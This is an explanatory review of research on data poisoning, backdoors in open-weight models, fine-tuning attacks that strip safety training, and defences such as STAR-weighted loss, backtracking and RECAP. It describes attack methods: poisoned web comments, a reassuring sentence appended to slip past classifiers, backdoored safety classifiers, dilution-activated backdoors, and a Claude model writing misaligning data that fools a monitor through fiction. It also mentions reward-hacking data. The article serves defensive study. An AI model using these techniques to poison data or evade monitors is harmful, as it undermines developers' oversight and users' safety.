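Graf and colleagues supplied a test of filtering in 2026. They studied comment sections, which let outsiders add text to many websites, and estimated how much of it would reach a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into stored copies of web pages. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the data as a product of three steps:

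$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of comments that remain after plain-text extraction, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters. The filters removed about 94 percent of the pages. The poison had little to do with this, because pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2 percent.

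At 0.13 percent, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. The real number could be much higher. Graf's planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3 percent as much poisoned text. The estimate also doesn't account for spam protection on the websites' own servers.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating poison but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims. Zhang and colleagues had expected both the prompt-repeating documents and those with false or biased claims to get past most filters. Rewriting is meant to preserve what a page claims, so a biased product comparison can survive it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before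 training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page over time, but they have not tested how well these measures work.

Closer inspection of a smaller dataset can fail too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge mostly missed 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 harmless ones.

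### What a downloaded model may contain

Anyone who builds on downloaded weights starts after pretraining, when it is too late to filter the training data. They usually can't inspect the data either, since developers of leading open-weight models such as Llama 2 did not publish it. The weights may therefore contain a backdoor that neither the person who downloads them nor the company that released them knows about. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove such a backdoor. The gibberish backdoor survived both SFT and DPO, and when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly.

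The alternative is to search the weights for a trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, released in 2026, has the model generate text freely, since it may reproduce poisoned documents it has memorised, and then looks for suspicious strings that recur. In one test on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Free generation works less well when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 generated texts was related to a backdoor about Harry Potter.

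*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoor detection by a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The best method added candidate strings to test prompts one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had always included the trigger among some 24,000 candidates. A real defender could not be sure of having it on the list, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token phrases alone. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the planted trigger and turned up general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

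Hughes and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, with 1 to 10 percent of the examples poisoned, so their results may not carry over to the much smaller amounts of poison in pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, using different amounts of poisoned data, and check which ones still work after post-training. For example, a backdoor might make the model give a fixed, harmless reply to a nonsense string. Because developers would know the triggers, they could also use the models to test detection tools. Outside researchers cannot afford full-scale pretraining, so these experiments would give them direct evidence of what the 2024 study could only approximate.

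A safeguard classifier such as Llama Guard would offer little protection against some of these attacks, because none of its categories covers gibberish or biased product recommendations. Llama Guard is also a fine-tuned Llama model, so it could inherit a backdoor from its own pretraining. One group of models in *ToxScreen* demonstrates the danger, although their poison was added in fine-tuning. They act as safety classifiers, and a single added word makes them label a harmful prompt "safe".

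## Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning and reasoning

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even without a hidden trigger. Companies that host models often let customers fine-tune them on uploaded examples, and a few harmful examples can make a model answer requests it used to refuse. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmful examples in one language also weaken a model's safety in others. Chi was the last author and one of two joint advisers.

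The team took 100 harmful requests with compliant answers and translated them from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on one language at a time, then sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests in many languages. A reply counted as harmful only if both Llama Guard 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model flagged it. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Qwen2 after training on the English examples.

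| Language of request | Original model | After fine-tuning | Original with shared weights copied in | Same, after freezing the first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 | 17.5 |

English examples did almost as much damage in Chinese as in English. The models could still answer general-knowledge questions, so ordinary performance tests would not reveal the damage.

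To explain the spread, Poppi and coauthors looked for the weights responsible. They multiplied the change in each weight by the loss gradient, which measures how strongly that weight affects the probability of a harmful answer. They then selected the top 20 percent of weights for each language. In Qwen2, about 46 percent of the selected weights were the same for every language tested, and these shared weights made up roughly 9 percent of all weights. Copying only the shared weights into the original model produced the results in the fourth column.

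Freezing these weights did not protect the model. When the team repeated the attack, fine-tuning changed a different set, which did similar damage (last column). Once someone has produced the altered weights, others can reuse them without any training. The team copied a set into a version of Llama 3.1 that outside developers had adapted to Turkish. Harmful replies to Turkish requests rose from 2.9 to 19.4 percent, although the team had not used Turkish to find the weights.

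Larger models may be easier to corrupt. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. GPT models remained vulnerable even with moderation systems in place.

### Why filtering whole examples falls short

A provider's simplest defence is to run each uploaded example through a safeguard classifier and drop whatever it flags. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tests this filter and proposes a finer-grained method that uses the same classifiers, including Llama Guard. Most of its experiments fine-tune the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and measure the share of the model's replies to harmful requests that GPT-4o rates as safe.

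When a classifier filters training data, the harmful examples it misses stay in. On a dataset of purely harmful examples, IBM's Granite Guardian missed 3 percent and Llama Guard 3-8B missed 18 percent. After training on what remained, the model gave safe replies to 79.23 percent of the requests in the AdvBench test set when Granite Guardian was the filter, but only 56.35 percent when Llama Guard was.

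A filter also works poorly when one response mixes safe and unsafe parts. Suppose a response opens with a refusal, gives instructions for breaking into a database, and ends with another refusal. Accepting it trains the model on the instructions, but rejecting it discards the refusals too. An attacker can exploit this by adding a reassuring sentence to the end of each harmful response. This attack raised Granite Guardian's miss rate from 3 to 34 percent, and the safety score after training fell to 14.81.

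### Scoring a response as it unfolds

The proposed method asks the classifier for a verdict on the unfinished response at regular intervals. The result is the STAR score, short for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a response, $y_{1:t}$, it is

$$\mathrm{STAR}(x, y_{1:t}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

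Here $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ and $\ell_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the logits, the raw scores that the classifier gives the two verdicts before converting them into probabilities. Equal logits give a STAR score of 0.5, and a "safe" logit 2.2 higher than the "unsafe" one gives 0.9. In the database example, the score rises during the opening refusal, drops sharply at the instructions and recovers at the end.

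The authors divide each response into chunks of five tokens and give every token in a chunk the same score. The training loss for a token in chunk $k$ is

$$\mathrm{STAR}_k \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + (1-\mathrm{STAR}_k)\cdot\lambda\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$, is the ordinary imitation loss, which is low when the model gives the customer's token a high probability. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the KL divergence between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original's, so it penalises the new model for departing from the original's behaviour. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.5.

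In a chunk that scores 0.9, imitation has a weight of 0.9 and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In a chunk that scores 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Training therefore copies the safe chunk almost as usual, and on the unsafe chunk it mostly keeps the model close to its original behavior. In the paper's terms, this is dynamic safety shaping, and keep-or-drop filtering is static.

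They tested it on entirely harmful data and on grade-school maths problems with 5 percent harmful examples mixed in. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 75.45 on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, and 90.19 on AdvBench.

| Training method | HEx-PHI, all harmful | AdvBench, all harmful | HEx-PHI, 5% harmful | AdvBench, 5% harmful | Maths accuracy, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85 | 3.27 | 5.15 | 4.23 | 32.98 |
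| Filtering | 56.36 | 79.23 | 41.82 | 55.19 | 34.65 |
| STAR-weighted loss | 72.12 | 89.42 | 85.45 | 95.00 | 36.39 |

The paper's headline figure is a 20.41 percent improvement over filtering in the all-harmful case. This averages two relative gains, 28.0 percent on HEx-PHI and 12.9 percent on AdvBench, which equal 15.8 and 10.2 percentage points.

When all the data is harmful, a provider could get the same result by declining the job, since the data contains nothing worth learning. The 5 percent case is closer to what an honest but careless customer might upload, and there the advantage over filtering is much larger. But the researchers chose $\lambda$ in that same case, so the scores reported for it are the best of the four values they tried. Two of the other three values also gave AdvBench scores of about 94, and the largest gave 82. The method even made the model safer than the original.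 The loss does not obviously explain this, because its safety term only pulls the model back towards where it started.

The method also withstood the reassuring sentence, scoring 84.62 on AdvBench compared with 14.81 for filtering. The sentence raises the classifier's score only near the end of a response, after the harmful chunks have received low scores.

The paper argues that its method tolerates weak classifiers because it lost 3.84 points, while filtering lost 22.88. But the two figures involve different classifiers, a larger Granite Guardian for the new method and Llama Guard 3-8B for filtering. With Llama Guard 3-8B, the new method scored 90.19, slightly more than with the original Granite Guardian. Comparing the two methods with the same classifier is therefore more favourable to the new method, but it undercuts the paper's statement that safety tracks the classifier's miss rate.

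### What the safety theorem adds

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi)$ be the probability that model $\pi$ gives a harmful response. The theorem states that the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ and the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}} + \delta_{\text{chunk}}$$

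where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence over whole responses and $\delta_{\text{chunk}}$ is the classifier's worst-case miss rate on a harmful chunk.

The appendix first proves the same inequality without $\delta_{\text{chunk}}$. That version follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. It holds for any fine-tuned model, however it was trained. Since $\delta_{\text{chunk}}$ cannot be negative, including it only loosens the limit.

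The limit is also loose. If the new model diverges from the old by just 0.01 per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 2. The limit's square-root term is then also 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A good classifier might help by keeping the divergence small on harmful requests, but the theorem doesn't account for that benefit, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

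### Training data that passes inspection

Both filtering and STAR depend on a classifier recognising harmful text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed a Claude model to write training data that would make a small model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. A classifier that rates such a story as safe would give it a STAR score near 1, and the model would train on it as usual.

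Even an accurate test of one dataset can mislead if the provider later combines it with others. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that did little alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean ones. In an experiment from the accompanying paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists still answered in English. When the researchers mixed in lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the second model answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael.

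Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the name and the number task always occurring together in the poisoned data, so training links the German habit to the task. Clean lists contain the task without the habit, so the name becomes the better explanation for it. A similar experiment used examples of cheating on coding tasks and a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 7 percent of responses were misaligned after training on the cheating examples alone, about the same as with no training. The rate was 16 percent when cheating examples made up a fifth of a mixed dataset, and it did not change under an ordinary prompt. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. A provider can reduce the risk by testing the final mixture as well as each upload.

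### Teaching a model to take back an unsafe start

No screen catches all harmful training or prompting, so Chi and others also worked on models that can recover after starting an unsafe response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to produce a special reset token when a response becomes unsafe and then start again. The serving software deletes everything up to the token, so the user sees only the new response. Chi was second author to Yiming Zhang, who also co-led the pretraining poisoning study.

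Training has two stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model receives a prompt and the beginning of an unsafe response, cut at a point where Llama Guard 2 flags it. It learns to continue with the reset token and a safe response. The loss leaves out the unsafe beginning, so the model does not learn to write it.
- **Preference training with DPO.** In some pairs, the better answer resets after an unsafe start and the worse one carries on. In others, the better answer is safe throughout and the worse one resets for no reason.

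Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2 percent of the harmful test prompts after the first training stage, and on 49.9 percent after the second. With backtracking, it gave unsafe replies to 1.5 percent of 1,033 prompts, compared with 5.2 percent for a model trained on the same data without backtracking, a reduction of about 3.5-fold. The abstract gives the starting figure as 6.1 percent and calls the new model four times as safe, but the results table lists 6.1 percent as the rate for Google's Gemma 2 2B with backtracking (10.8 percent without).

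Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and judged the results, so the test could miss any harm the classifier fails to detect. Resetting also delayed the first visible word by about a second on harmful prompts, but the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

The benefit was larger under attack. When an attacker could write the opening words of the reply, the success rate against Llama fell from 85.0 to 2.6 percent. An attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded on 21.0 percent of prompts, down from 73.0 percent, and the most effective attack still succeeded on 37.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all their models remain far from adequately robust.

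Restarting a response is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any earlier point and replace either everything after it or only the part that needs correction. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a shorter signal, with one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

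### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives mistakes more chances to accumulate. Peng and colleagues, with Chi as last author, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a weakly safety-trained model and made other models continue from them. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.20 to 35.14 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to prevent this, because the model trains only on reasoning it began itself.

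Their method, RECAP, starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage during training. The passage leans towards complying if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model continues the reasoning from there, and its reward depends only on the final answer. Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, not the inserted ones.

For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ becomes an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

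$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four attempts start from the same flawed reasoning, and only one recovers. It gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training therefore makes the recovery more likely. The method discards a prompt if every attempt fails or every attempt does well, because there is nothing to compare.

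The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems with no flawed reasoning inserted. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Standard training is the same reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning.

| Test | Original | Standard training | RECAP |
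|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (Fortress) | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 |

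Standard training made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP avoided this side effect. The jailbreak tests included no inserted reasoning, so the skill carried over to ordinary use. Across this model and a 14-billion-parameter one, the paper reports average relative gains over standard training of 12.3 percent (about 10 percentage points) on direct harmful requests and 21.0 percent (about 15 points) on jailbreaks.

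Three further experiments varied the inserted reasoning. Adding it to half of the harmful prompts worked best. When every harmful prompt had it, the model did not learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. Longer passages helped up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting none, since the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning without having to correct it.

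RECAP also held up when attackers replaced the whole chain of thought (98.08 percent safe, against 70.29 with standard training) and when they reinserted the flawed reasoning three times (97.44 against 69.65). It was weaker against jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as a programming task, where 15 to 21 percent of answers were still unsafe. All these attacks change the prompt or the reasoning, not the weights.

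### Who can use these methods

A company that hosts fine-tuning sees the customer's data, chooses the loss and keeps the original model for comparison, so it can apply STAR to every job. It can also hide from users the text that a backtracking model deletes. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run ordinary fine-tuning instead, which left the small Llama model with safety scores below 5. They can also set the reset token's probability to zero without any training. Zhang and colleagues describe protecting open weights from malicious fine-tuning as an open problem beyond the scope of their method.

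Tamper-resistant training is meant to build protection into the weights before release. *Shape it Up!* tests a related defence, Vaccine, which applies adversarial training before the customer's fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the model's safety scores were only 10.61 and 10.96. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 9.39 percent, compared with 47.54 for the original model. Random guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the model probably often failed to produce a valid answer. The test used Vaccine's published settings, and settings chosen for this model might have done better. Language coverage is another gap, since Poppi and colleagues noted in 2024 that existing defences had focused on English.

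A different approach is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Refusal training leaves it there, which is why 100 examples can be enough to bring it out. Developers can filter dangerous material from the pretraining data, or confine what the model learns from it to a subset of the parameters that they can easily delete after training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on the second option. Anyone who wanted the knowledge back would have to teach it to the model again, so the strength of the protection depends on how much data and computing power that takes.
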